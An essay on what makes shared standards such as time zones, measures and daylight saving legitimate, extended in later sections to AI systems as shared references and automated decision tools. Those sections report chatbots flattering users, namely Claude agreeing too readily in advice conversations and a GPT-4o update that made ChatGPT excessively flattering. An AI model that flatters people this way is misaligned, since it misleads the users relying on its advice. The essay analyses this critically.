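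People who refused a standard seldom changed its content. Resistance in Bangor did not change the use of the 75th meridian as the basis for eastern time, and resistance in Brazil did not change the length of the metre. People had more room to bargain over who had to use a standard, and from when. The boundaries of the American time zones were an exception to this pattern. After 1918 a town or state that disliked its zone could petition the Interstate Commerce Commission, and over the following decades the commission moved the eastern zone's boundary westward until the zone included all of Ohio and most of Michigan. In 1883 Bangor had no such public body to petition, only the railways, which had already printed the timetable.

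## What makes a standard legitimate

Bangor's voters rejected standard time by more than five to one, but three years later the city had it. By then it was useful to anyone there who caught trains or wrote to a bank in Boston. Its usefulness doesn't show that the railways were entitled to choose it, or that the people of Bangor had accepted it.

A standard is useful if people do better with it than without it. People acquiesce in a standard if they go along with it for any reason, including that refusing is too much trouble. Its legitimacy, in the normative sense, depends on whether the people who set it had the right to do so. An office clerk in Bombay in 1930 might have found standard time useful for catching trains and acquiesced in it at work, while denying that a viceroy had the right to impose it.

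### The argument from benefit

Defenders of uniform time seldom discussed who was entitled to set it. They pointed to the gains, and seem to have thought that was enough. Their reasoning, with the missing steps filled in, goes roughly like this:

1. Nearly everyone does better when people share one standard than when they use several.
2. This standard is one that everyone could share.
3. So nearly everyone has a reason to follow it.
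4. If nearly everyone has a reason to follow a standard, the people who made it were entitled to set it.
5. So its makers were entitled to set it, and the standard is legitimate.

The first premise is often true, but it rests on comparing the standard only with confusion, and almost any standard looks good in that comparison. In the game between the town and the railway, the town did better on railway time than if the two had used different times, but worse than if both had kept local time.

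The third step holds only if enough people follow the standard to give others a reason to follow it too. Before that, people may have a reason to keep the old one. "Nearly everyone" also leaves some people out, and they may be made worse off for everyone else's convenience.

The fourth premise is the weakest. If a man parks his lorry across one of the two roads into a village, every driver has good reason to take the other. He has changed what it makes sense for people to do, as a railway does when it prints a timetable, but he hasn't acquired a right to direct traffic. Still, one of the most influential modern theories of authority comes close to accepting this premise.

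### Raz: authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that one person normally has authority over another if following the first person's directions would help the second act on the reasons he already has better than relying on his own judgement would. Raz called this the service conception of authority.

A traveller with a ten o'clock train to catch already has a reason to be on the platform when it leaves. If she goes by the sun, she may be twenty minutes out, but if she goes by the station clock, she will be on time. Raz adds that an authority's direction should replace a person's own calculation, not be weighed alongside it. If the traveller split the difference between the clock and her own guess, she would still be ten minutes out.

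On Raz's account, authority varies by person and by subject. The station clock may settle the time for the traveller but not for a farmer who deals only with neighbours on local time. Even a standard that helps nearly everyone would have no authority over the rest. In 2006 Raz added that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. The exact minute of noon probably meets this condition for most people, though Bombay's petitioners would have disagreed.

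Raz's theory works well for an astronomer who reports the time, but less well for someone who chooses which time a town will use. His test compares following an authority with acting on one's own judgement, not with following a different authority, so railway managers, a state legislature and a city council could all pass it. Because directions that everyone ignores help nobody, Raz also thought that an authority on matters of coordination must be able to get people to follow it, which favours whoever already runs the system.

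The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that a good adviser has no right to give orders. A client might do much better by obeying a financial planner in every detail, but the planner couldn't complain of disobedience if the client ignored the advice. The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz argued that Raz leaves out procedure, because citizens of a democracy care how a decision was made as well as whether it was good.

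The disagreement is about what gives someone a right to rule. If serving the people one directs is enough, the railways of 1883 had a fair claim over most travellers and shopkeepers. If the right also requires some standing to decide for others, the railways had no right to rule a town until its council voted.

### Beetham: rules, reasons and consent

In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), the political theorist David Beetham complained that Weber's sense of the word makes legitimacy a matter of good publicity. He proposed three tests:

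- The holder must have acquired the power, and must use it, according to established rules.
- Those rules must be justifiable by beliefs that the powerful and the people under them share.
- The people under the power must have expressed consent through their actions.

By the first test, railway managers were entitled to set their own timetables, but no established rule let them set a town's clocks. City councils had that power, and most councils in large cities used it. The second test gives a mixed result. Merchants and managers both valued convenience, but a labourer who thought noon belonged to God, or who feared a longer day, did not share the managers' justification.

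For his third test, Beetham counts only public acts that a society recognises as agreement, such as voting, swearing an oath or signing a contract, whatever the private motive. A council that passes an ordinance has consented in this sense, even if it did so for the sake of trade. A clerk who puts his watch back four minutes has not, because nobody treats setting a watch as a sign of agreement.

Raz and Beetham can reach opposite verdicts. If peasants and lord both believed that the lord had a right to define the bushel, and the peasants swore fealty every year, his power over it could pass all three of Beetham's tests. It would fail Raz's test, because a bushel that kept growing didn't help the peasants do what they had reason to do.

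### A rejected standard and an unused one

In 2006 Western Australia began a three-year trial of daylight saving time. Perth is two hours behind Sydney in winter, and three in summer if only Sydney moves its clocks forward. Many businesses wanted to keep the gap at two hours. In May 2009 almost 55 per cent of voters rejected daylight saving, as majorities had in 1975, 1984 and 1992.

The voters very likely understood the change, since they had just lived with it for three summers. The usefulness of a convention about daylight depends largely on what people want to do with their evenings, and they know that better than anyone. But a vote doesn't measure how much each person cares. If 55 people each lose 1 point and 45 each gain 3, the change produces a net gain of 80 points and still loses the vote. A government in that position has a good reason to look for a version under which the 55 would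 lose less and to hold another vote, but the net gain doesn't entitle it to ignore the result.

France's decimal hour is the opposite case, a compulsory legal standard that almost nobody used. By Raz's test it had no authority, because anyone who followed it would have missed their appointments. When a rule is meant to coordinate people, being lawful isn't enough to give it authority. Laws about measures can have just as little effect. In 1988 the US Congress made the metric system the preferred one for American trade, and supermarkets kept selling by the pound. Hardly anyone doubts that Congress had the right to do this, but the law gave shoppers no new reason to think in kilograms.

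A convention therefore has to be in use before it can have much authority. It doesn't follow that use is enough.

### How a standard becomes too costly to leave

In *Network Power* (2008), the legal scholar David Grewal argues that a shared standard, such as a language or a unit, becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. Past a certain point, people adopt it because everyone else has, whatever they think of it. Grewal argues that their choice is then free in form only, because the alternative is to be cut off. The standard becomes entrenched, meaning that it is too hard to leave because everyone else uses it.

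Suppose each person values an old standard at 3 points for its own sake and a new one at 0. Each person also gets 10 points times the share of people who use the same standard. If a share *x* has switched to the new standard, the old one gives each user 3 + 10(1 − *x*) points and the new one gives 10*x*.

| Share who have switched | Score on the old standard | Score on the new standard |
|---|---|---|
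| 0% | 13 | 0 |
| 30% | 10 | 3 |
| 50% | 8 | 5 |
| 65% | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 80% | 5 | 8 |
| 100% | 3 | 10 |

If less than 65 per cent of people use the new standard, nobody gains by switching to it alone. Above that share, everyone still on the old standard does better by switching, so everyone does. Each person then scores 10 points, down from 13 when they all used the old standard. Nobody goes back, because a lone user of the old standard would score 3. More than 35 per cent would have to return together to undo the change.

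In this example, no individual wants to switch first, but a government department, a large employer or a railway can move many people at once towards the 65 per cent threshold. The institution may itself gain from the change, and it doesn't need to persuade anyone else once the threshold is reached.

The example also gives a rough way to judge how much consent adoption involves. Someone who switches freely when a share *x* has already done so must rate the new standard, in itself, at least 10(1 − 2*x*) points above the old one. This threshold is 8 points when 10 per cent have switched, so early adopters must strongly prefer the new standard, but it falls to minus 8 when 90 per cent have switched, so late adopters may think the new standard much worse. An observer learns more from late refusal than from late adoption, because someone who still refuses when 90 per cent have switched must prefer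 the old standard by at least 8 points. Universal use shows only that nobody thinks the old standard better by more than 10 points, the full value of matching everyone else.

This doesn't make everyone who adopts a popular standard a victim. Many people would have chosen it anyway, and 10 points is much better than the 6.5 they would get at the threshold. The model assumes that everyone deals equally with everyone else and that converting between standards is impossible. If conversion were easy enough that matching everyone was worth only 2 points, a person on the new standard could go back alone and score 3 instead of 2. In this example, the new standard becomes entrenched only if matching is worth more than the old standard's advantage.

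If people get stuck with a standard, a legislature can move everyone back on the same day. One of the better tests of a standard's legitimacy is whether anyone can actually use that power. Daylight saving time is a current example.

### Trying to stop the clock changes

American clocks go forward on the second Sunday in March and back on the first Sunday in November (Parry, *Trump Reveals Why He Paused the Senate Debate on Daylight Saving Time*, 2026). Federal law lets a state stay on standard time all year, as Hawaii does, but not on daylight time. In July 2026 the House of Representatives voted 308 to 117 to make daylight time permanent (ABC News, *House passes bipartisan bill to make daylight saving time permanent*, 2026). The bill would let states opt out if they acted before it became law (CBS News, *House passes bill to make daylight saving time permanent*, 2026).

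In early November the Senate still had not passed the bill to make daylight saving time permanent, despite pressure from President Trump. Only 12 per cent of American adults favour the present system, according to a poll cited in ABC News' *Senate skeptical about making daylight saving time permanent despite Trump's pressure* (2026), but several Republican senators, many from northern states, oppose the bill because of late winter sunrises. Congress introduced year-round daylight time during the energy crisis of the winter of 1973–74, then repealed it by October 1974 after public support fell sharply, partly because children were walking to school in the dark. This supports the senators' caution, but it also shows that an American time rule can be reversed within a year when people dislike it. Unless the Senate acts, the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

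In September 2018, the European Commission proposed ending seasonal clock changes and letting each EU country choose permanent summer or winter time. Its online consultation had drawn 4.6 million replies, 84 per cent of them in favour of ending the changes, according to EconoTimes' *EU Clock Changes Continue as Council Has Yet to Agree* (2026). The respondents were not a random sample. The European Parliament backed the proposal by 410 votes to 192 in March 2019, but national governments have never agreed a position in the Council, so the existing directive stays in force. According to the Council of the EU's *Seasonal clock changes in the EU*, a position requires a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

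In 2025 Poland suggested a two-year trial of permanent summer time, and the other governments asked for more analysis. The Commission started a study of ten scenarios in February 2026 and expects results by the end of the year, according to the Council of the EU's *Ongoing study on discontinuing seasonal time changes* (2026). Lithuania, which will chair the Council from January 2027, hopes for a vote that June, according to nra.lv's *Zināms, kad Eiropā beidzot notiks balsojums par pulksteņa grozīšanas atcelšanu* (2026).

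Diplomatic sources told the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore that Germany wants at least two thirds of the countries to choose the same permanent time before anything changes. That is 18 countries, almost exactly the threshold in the example above. If every government insisted on the same condition, none would choose first. They could avoid this with promises that take effect only once 18 countries have made them.

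Canada's provinces and territories set their own time. In 2026, British Columbia, Alberta, Manitoba, the Northwest Territories and parts of north-western Ontario moved to permanent daylight time, according to Mersereau (2026) in *Permanent Daylight Saving Time means major changes in Canada*. Most of Ontario, Quebec, the Atlantic provinces and Nunavut still change their clocks.

British Columbia delayed permanent daylight time for years so that it could switch together with Washington, Oregon and California. Ali (2026), in *How some B.C. residents feel about permanent DST amid tech issues*, links the decision to go alone to the province's worsening relations with the United States. In terms of the threshold example, matching its neighbours had become less valuable, so the province could leave the shared standard. British Columbia also replaced its two seasonal time-zone names with one (The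 Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. adopts Pacific time, PCT, for new, year-round daylight time zone*).

The change was lawful, but some clocks didn't follow it. On 1 November, some Vancouver trains, laptops and game consoles automatically went back an hour. In an Angus Reid Institute survey soon afterwards, 59 per cent of British Columbians reported some difficulty or annoyance. Most phones and computers take their time rules from a shared database that volunteers maintain, so they follow a new law only after a software update.

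The same survey found that 55 per cent of British Columbians thought the province had made the right move. In a 2019 government survey, 93 per cent of 223,000 respondents wanted permanent daylight time. Those respondents chose to take part, which may explain much of the drop. But 32 per cent in the new survey would have preferred permanent standard time, so part of the disagreement is about what should replace the clock changes.

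That split helps explain why an unpopular system survives. Suppose 40 per cent of people want permanent summer time, 40 per cent want permanent winter time and 20 per cent want to keep switching. If both larger groups rank switching second, because it gives them their favourite time for part of the year, it beats either alternative by 60 to 40 in a head-to-head vote. Switching can therefore survive even though it is few people's first choice and no one is blocking the majority. Polls that ask only whether people like changing their clocks can't show this.

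### The cost of an hour of evening light

In *Sunset Time and the Economic Effects of Social Jetlag* (2019), the economists Osea Giuntella and Fabrizio Mazzonna found a drawback of time zones that William Allen and the railway managers did not foresee. They compared people living on either side of American time-zone borders, who get almost the same sunlight. Clocks on the eastern side are an hour ahead, so the sun sets an hour later there by the clock.

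This matters because work and school start at the same clock time in both zones, and evening light delays sleep. Giuntella and Mazzonna found that people on the eastern side, where the sun sets later by the clock, slept 19 minutes less a night on average, or about 115 hours a year. The loss was larger for people who started work early and for parents of school-age children, as one would expect if fixed schedules were the cause.

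They also found more obesity, diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer on the late-sunset side, and wages about 3 per cent lower. These results are less certain than the sleep result. Time-zone borders often follow state lines, and states differ in taxes, hospitals and industries. Comparing places close to a border removes only some of these differences.

The finding complicates the earlier idea that people are the best judges of a convention about daylight. Between 1918 and the 1960s, communities in Ohio and Michigan asked to join the eastern zone, partly because they liked lighter evenings. If Giuntella and Mazzonna are right, the extra light cut into their sleep, and nobody at the time could have told them by how much. People who now support permanent daylight time are asking for lighter evenings in winter too, and under it the sun in Vancouver will rise at 9:07 on New Year's Day.

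For Raz, whether a standard serves people is a question of fact, so a standard can lose its authority over some of them before anyone notices. In Beetham's terms, a shared justification can weaken when people learn about a drawback. On both accounts, a good initial decision doesn't make a standard permanently legitimate.

### Five conditions

These theories and cases suggest five conditions for judging a standard:

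- **Answerable author:** the people it affects can question or replace whoever sets it.
- **Checkability:** they can find out whether the reference they get is right.
- **Room for revision:** somebody can change it when it works badly, and move everyone at once if necessary.
- **Fair costs:** the losses don't fall mainly on people who gain little.
- **Tolerated exceptions:** those whom it doesn't suit can keep another standard without punishment.

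Grewal calls a standard malleable if its users can revise it, and compatible if they can use another standard alongside it. These qualities are close to room for revision and tolerated exceptions.

The conditions can partly make up for one another. The American railways did poorly on the first condition. The historian Michael O'Malley told Hajela, in *Management of ‘time’ long been political concept*, that the railways agreed on four zones and "just announced it". But a town could refuse, which made the announcement easier to defend. As more people adopted standard time, refusing became harder, and the case for putting the zones under a public body grew stronger. A standard's author most needs to be answerable when the standard has become hard to leave.

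The entries below are judgements about how each standard worked in practice, and several could reasonably go the other way.

| Standard | Answerable author | Checkability | Room for revision | Fair costs | Tolerated exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lord's bushel, before 1789 | No; complaints often went to the lord's own court | Only where an old bushel survived | Mostly on the lord's terms | No | No |
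| Town clocks, 1300s–1400s | Partly; councils, often run by merchants | Good, by sundial | Good; councils could rewrite hourly rules | Mixed; some traders entered markets last | Few within a town |
| Berlin mean time, 1810 | Weak; magistrates and academicians | Fair, with a printed table | By official order | Mostly | Officially none |
| Worst mill masters' clocks, early 1800s | No | Poor; some masters banned watches | Only by the master | No | No |
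| Public clock in British factories, from 1844 | Partly; Parliament, which few workers could elect | Good | Yes, by new Acts | Better for workers | No |
| American railway time, 1883 | No | Good in towns with a time signal | Weak until 1918 | Worst at zone edges | Yes; towns could refuse |
| French metre, 1799–1840 | Varied with the regime | Good; public metres and stamped weights | Yes; the 1812 compromise | Mixed; shoppers had to relearn | Until 1840 |
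| Indian Standard Time, 1906 | No; a colonial government | Good | Little under British rule | Heaviest far from the chosen meridian | Yes, in Bombay |
| UTC without leap seconds, from 2027 | Partly; government delegates | Specialists only | Yes, by vote of member states | Mostly; some navigators and astronomers must adapt | Yes; GPS time, for example |

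## AI in daily decisions: where the comparison with clocks holds and fails

Clocks and measures each answer one narrow question, such as what time it is or how long something is. AI systems answer almost any kind of question, and employers and governments also use them to make decisions about people.

### What AI systems help to settle

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, said in July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). By December, more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT every week, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report.

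The largest study of what people ask ChatGPT is OpenAI's own, in which a language model sorts a million messages from adult users by topic each month. In September 2026, practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and health questions, made up 28.1 per cent of messages, and writing made up 21.4 per cent (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Looking things up had about the same share as writing (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). Only 32.2 per cent of messages concerned work, down from 51.6 per cent in July 2024. Americans who used ChatGPT for work used it most often to make decisions, which accounted for 21.6 per cent of their work requests (Rijo, 2026, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*).

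OpenAI's figures leave out business accounts and people who don't let the company train on their conversations. Instead of using the company's data, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their full histories, 202,590 conversations in all. In each country, 55 to 64 per cent of conversations were about personal matters. The participants did paid piecework online and two thirds were men, so they don't represent their countries, but the result broadly agrees with OpenAI's.

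Some people ask chatbots for advice on personal decisions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, and found that 6 per cent asked for this kind of advice. Of these, 27 per cent were about health, 26 per cent careers, 12 per cent relationships and 11 per cent personal finance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) surveyed 121 people, of whom 45 per cent said they asked a chatbot about personal decisions at least a few times a week. The 6 and 45 per cent figures can both be right, because someone who asks for advice every week may also have many conversations about other things.

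Search engines now often answer questions in addition to ranking pages. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found an AI-written summary on 18 per cent of their Google searches. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one.

Employers use AI to sort job applications. In a 2025 survey by the Society for Human Resource Management, an American professional body, 43 per cent of organisations used AI in personnel work, up from 26 per cent a year earlier. Britain's welfare department uses a machine-learning model to flag requests for advance payments that staff should check for fraud.

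People can ignore a chatbot's advice, but job applicants and benefit claimants can't ignore a score that an AI system gives them, and they may not know it exists.

### Who writes an AI rulebook

In an AI rulebook, a developer states how its model should behave. Anthropic calls its rulebook a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026 and announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version arranges the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

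OpenAI's Model Spec ranks who can give the model instructions. OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers who build products on a model can direct it within those boundaries, and users can direct it within whatever limits remain (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its rules about style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little help with hard cases.

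A developer can't set a model's behaviour as directly as a keeper sets a clock. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude agreed too readily with the user in 9 per cent of advice conversations, and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. To train the next model, they wrote artificial conversations in which users pressed Claude in the ways that had drawn out this behaviour. Claude produced two replies to each, and a second copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The next model, Opus 4.7, was about half as likely as Opus 4.6 to flatter people who asked about relationships. Many other things had changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't claim that this training caused the drop.

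The rulebook is therefore a statement of aims that models don't fully meet. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report of a Reuters story, says that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully follow the new Spec and that the company is looking for better ways to train them.

Company staff write these documents and can change them at any time. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and had revised parts of the Spec as a result, though the company decided which views to adopt.

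### The argument from clocks to AI

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum compared computers with clocks. He had written ELIZA, an early chatbot, in the 1960s, and it disturbed him that people confided in it. He described the clock as an autonomous machine, one that runs by itself on an internal model of part of the world, in this case the movement of the planets. He thought it had changed how people saw the world as well as what they could do in it. For instance, they began to eat when the hands reached a certain mark instead of when they were hungry. Weizenbaum considered this reality poorer than the old one because people had stopped trusting their own experience. He feared that computers would do the same to human judgement, and argued that nobody should hand them tasks that call for wisdom, however capable they became.

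More recent writers make narrower comparisons. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggests that new ways of dealing with computers may become as pervasive as standard time did in the nineteenth century. Lehrer (2026), in *AI and the End of Territorial Time*, thinks AI may weaken time zones, because if a machine can produce a design or program in seconds, people will spend their time agreeing on what to make, and they needn't be awake at the same hour to do that.

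None of these writers quite makes the argument that matters most for authority, which goes like this:

1. People who ran shared references, such as clocks and timetables, came to set everyday rules for others.
2. AI systems are becoming shared references.
3. So the companies that make AI systems will come to set everyday rules.

Comparing AI with clocks can mislead. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes an "analogy trap", in which lawmakers treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure. Each comparison captures part of the truth and hides the rest, and the resulting laws conflict. The paper proposes treating some AI systems as a new kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses, but it also describes reasoning by analogy as a normal way for institutions to learn. The useful test of the clock comparison is whether AI shares the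 features that gave the keepers of clocks their power.

The people who ran a shared standard gained power over everyday rules mainly where others lost something by not following it, so the claim that public clocks, standard time and uniform measures changed who sets those rules is too broad. Passengers who ignored railway time could miss their trains, but London's shopkeepers lost nothing by ignoring Greenwich time.

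Whether AI systems are becoming shared references depends on the use. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, counts a system as infrastructure when others organise their work around it, when people need access to it to take part, and when replacing it would cause serious disruption. A model may meet all three tests for a software team that builds its whole routine around it, but it meets none for someone who asks it about a rash. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI already counts as infrastructure, partly because it needs collective management. But whether the public should manage AI collectively is the point in dispute, so it can't be used as evidence.

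Heavy use doesn't prove influence either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people chose how much money to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. They gave £25.80, £28.30 and £30.40 on average, respectively. These differences were small enough to be chance, although the AI wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers. The study covered one decision about a modest sum, so it can't show the effect of asking the same adviser for years.

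The philosopher Seth Lazar's work supports a similar conclusion without the comparison with clocks. He calls some AI and other automated systems "automatic authorities" because they largely determine what people may know, what they may have and what their options will be. A search engine affects what people may know, a benefits system what they may have, and a hiring screen what their options will be. On Lazar's account, such systems already exercise power over people individually, whether or not everyone receives the same signal, as they do from a public clock.

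### Average hours and average pay

The choice of when to call it noon is nearly arbitrary. A town can set its clocks sixteen minutes away from local time and lose little, provided everyone does the same. But agreement can't make a wrong answer right when the question is whether a woman owes money to the state. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials treated that question as if it were a convention like noon.

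From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated system to claim back welfare payments. It compared records and used no machine learning. The law based each payment on what the person had earned that fortnight, but the tax office often knew only what employers had paid over the whole year. If people didn't supply old payslips, the system divided the yearly total equally among the fortnights and treated the result as their pay for each one.

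Suppose, to simplify the rules, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight. A claimant can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. A woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims for the second half. She earned A$19,500 over the year, an average of A$750 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight in the second half | Real pay | Averaged pay |
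|---|---|---|
| Pay | A$0 | A$750 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$325 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$175 |

She received A$6,500 over thirteen fortnights and was entitled to all of it. The system calculates that she should have received A$2,275 and demands A$4,225 back. Averaging is safe only for people whose pay hardly varied, and people who need benefits for part of a year are the least likely to have had steady pay.

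In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato by averaging was invalid. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each, and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government returned the money, dropped the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

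Mean time is also an average over the year, and it replaced the solar time that people could observe for themselves. It works because people mostly want to agree on when noon is. But a person whose average income includes last winter's wages may still be unable to pay this fortnight's rent.

The contrast isn't perfect, since the fortnight is itself a convention. Parliament could have based benefits on yearly income, as it does with income tax, and then the averaging would have been lawful. But it chose fortnights, and the department in effect replaced Parliament's rule with another. Robodebt was therefore partly a dispute about who could change a convention, and a court could settle it because the rule was in a statute.

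Chatbots also settle some matters of convention, such as how long a cover letter should be or how a polite refusal should sound. If hundreds of millions of people ask the same few systems, employers may come to expect letters like the ones those systems write, and applicants who write differently may look careless. The comparison with clocks holds well in these cases. The rule could have been different, people follow it because others do, and the company that chose the default never had to order anyone to adopt it.

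### Many answers, few models

Everyone who looks at a town clock sees the same time, but two people who ask a chatbot the same question may get different answers, depending on how they word it and what they said earlier. OpenAI's new Spec includes guidance on how models should use past conversations and memories.

Some of the variation in a chatbot's answers depends on what the user wants to hear. Anthropic found that Claude flattered users in 18 per cent of conversations in which they pushed back against its advice, and in 9 per cent of those in which they didn't. A husband and wife who separately describe the same quarrel to a chatbot may both come away believing they were right. A chatbot that does this is no use as a shared reference for settling quarrels, just as a clock that ran slow for people who were late would be no use for arranging a meeting.

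But answers that differ in wording can still lean the same way. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) examined conversations that patients had with a health chatbot before seeing a doctor. The chatbot, not the patient, usually brought up medicines and tests. It was very cautious about medicines and tended to encourage tests. The researchers suggest this is because a bad reaction to a drug could bring any developer legal trouble, while patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. If they are right, thousands of different conversations could push a health system towards more testing.

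Many products run on the same few models, so a change by one company can affect many people at once. In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the chatbot flatter people excessively. The company began to withdraw the update after three days.

Models from different companies are also more alike than they may seem. Elliot Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have matched a third of the time.

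Sharing one AI system matters most when its answers are decisions about people. Suppose ten employers each have a 30 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. If all ten use one system that gives her the same score every time, the chance is 30 per cent. No single employer would notice the change, since each would make the same number of mistakes as before. Real employers fall somewhere between these extremes, because they set different requirements and people usually review some of the results.

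### Showing that an answer is wrong

A person with a watch and a reliable time signal can show that a public clock is four minutes slow. Many questions people ask chatbots have no comparable standard for checking the answer. If Claude advises someone to stay in a job and they do, nobody can find out how leaving would have gone.

Other answers can be plainly wrong, but the person asking often can't tell. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) selected 15,555 real health conversations from four countries and rated roughly one in five as high-risk, based on the replies alone. That rating measures how risky the advice looks, not how many people were harmed. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), people who searched with ChatGPT reported judging the information's relevance or credibility fewer times than people who used Google.

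A chatbot is in some ways easier to check than Berlin's academy clock was after 1810. A user can ask for sources and read them, or ask a rival system the same question. But a second opinion is less useful when systems tend to make the same mistakes, much as London's second wire from Greenwich gave no protection against an error at Greenwich.

Scores about people are harder to check because the people scored may never see them. The Dutch probation service used a statistical tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate how likely someone was to reoffend, and its staff used the results in advising judges. In February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate reported that the estimates were wrong in about a fifth of cases, or nearly 9,000 a year. Among other mistakes, the service had swapped the formulas for prisoners and suspects. The service stopped using the tool.

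A suspect could not have found the swapped formulas, and probation officers had used the scores for years without noticing the error. The inspectorate could find it because it had the right to look inside the system. Britain's factory inspectors could name a public clock that anyone could read, but no such public reference exists for a person's risk of reoffending.

### The speed of change

By 1450, more than a century after the first public clocks, only about one in five European cities had one. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and had more than a billion users in under four years, while Facebook took more than eight. Towns had generations to work out rules for timing markets, schools and sermons by the clock. People have had only a few years to work out rules for asking a chatbot about their health, and the models have changed many times in that period.

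Speed also removes a check on officials. Before Robodebt, staff looked into about 20,000 suspected overpayments a year, while the automated system sent out up to 20,000 notices a week. The old process was slow partly because somebody had to look at each case, and a person looking at payslips would have seen the fortnights with no pay.

But slow change didn't always give people more control. France took forty years to make the metric system fully compulsory, and shoppers gained no say over the length of the metre in that time. Quick change can also be easier to undo. OpenAI took days to reverse an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, whereas Congress took 35 years to put the boundaries of American time zones under a public body.

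A developer can correct a mistake only after someone notices it. Users noticed the flattery themselves and posted examples. Correcting a formula takes no more work than withdrawing an update, but the errors in OxRec lasted much longer because the people who saw the scores had nothing to compare them with.

### Leaving a clock and leaving a chatbot

Bangor kept its own time for three years after the railways changed theirs. Defenders of AI companies say that users today have an easier way out, because they can switch to another chatbot or change the settings of the one they have. OpenAI's 2023 post *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* took a version of this position, proposing that each user should be able to customise the system within limits set by society. If enough people dislike one company's rulebook, competitors have a reason to offer a better one.

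The history of clocks supports this defence more than its critics tend to admit. Standard time became hard to abandon because each person needed to keep the same time as everyone else. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe gains nothing if the neighbours use the same chatbot, so the company that runs it has less power over its users than a railway had over a town.

People can become stuck with one AI system in other ways. A chatbot with a record of someone's medical worries over two years is more useful to them than a new one, and a firm that has built its procedures around one model would have to test them all again to switch. Switching also helps little if the rival's answers lean the same way. Still, 22 per cent of the people who asked Claude for guidance mentioned also consulting friends, family, professionals or other sources. The real figure may well be higher, because people don't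 always mention it.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri thinks the important question is whether people accept a power as rightful, not whether they have a choice or get good results (*Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, 2026). His main example is social media. The platforms let far more people reach a wide audience, but the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should decide who gets heard. Similarly, an AI system could be accurate, safe and even benevolent without people accepting that its makers had the right to set its rules.

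Abiri therefore wants public bodies to adopt the rulebooks for AI systems that seriously affect people. These bodies would publish their reasons, revise the rules on a schedule and let people challenge decisions before someone impartial. Because no single public could speak for users everywhere, he suggests that countries or cities add their own rules to a common base. He also warns that a company can gain acceptance it hasn't earned by publishing a rulebook that looks good but changes little in practice.

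His argument is more convincing for some uses than for others. Readers don't vote on the contents of an encyclopaedia or a newspaper's health column, and few think this makes the editors illegitimate. A chatbot that explains how to treat a burn is closer to an adviser than to a ruler, and its users can ignore its advice. The case for public rules grows stronger with the adviser's reach, because a system that advises a billion people can shift what a whole society takes for granted. It is strongest for systems that screen or score people, because the people affected didn't choose the system.

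User choice doesn't help a job applicant, because the employer picks the software. Derek Mobley, an American in his forties, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs with companies that used Workday's software and that all of them turned him down. He is suing Workday for discrimination. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed his age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged forty and over. Workday denies that its tools discriminate. It told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period covered by the case.

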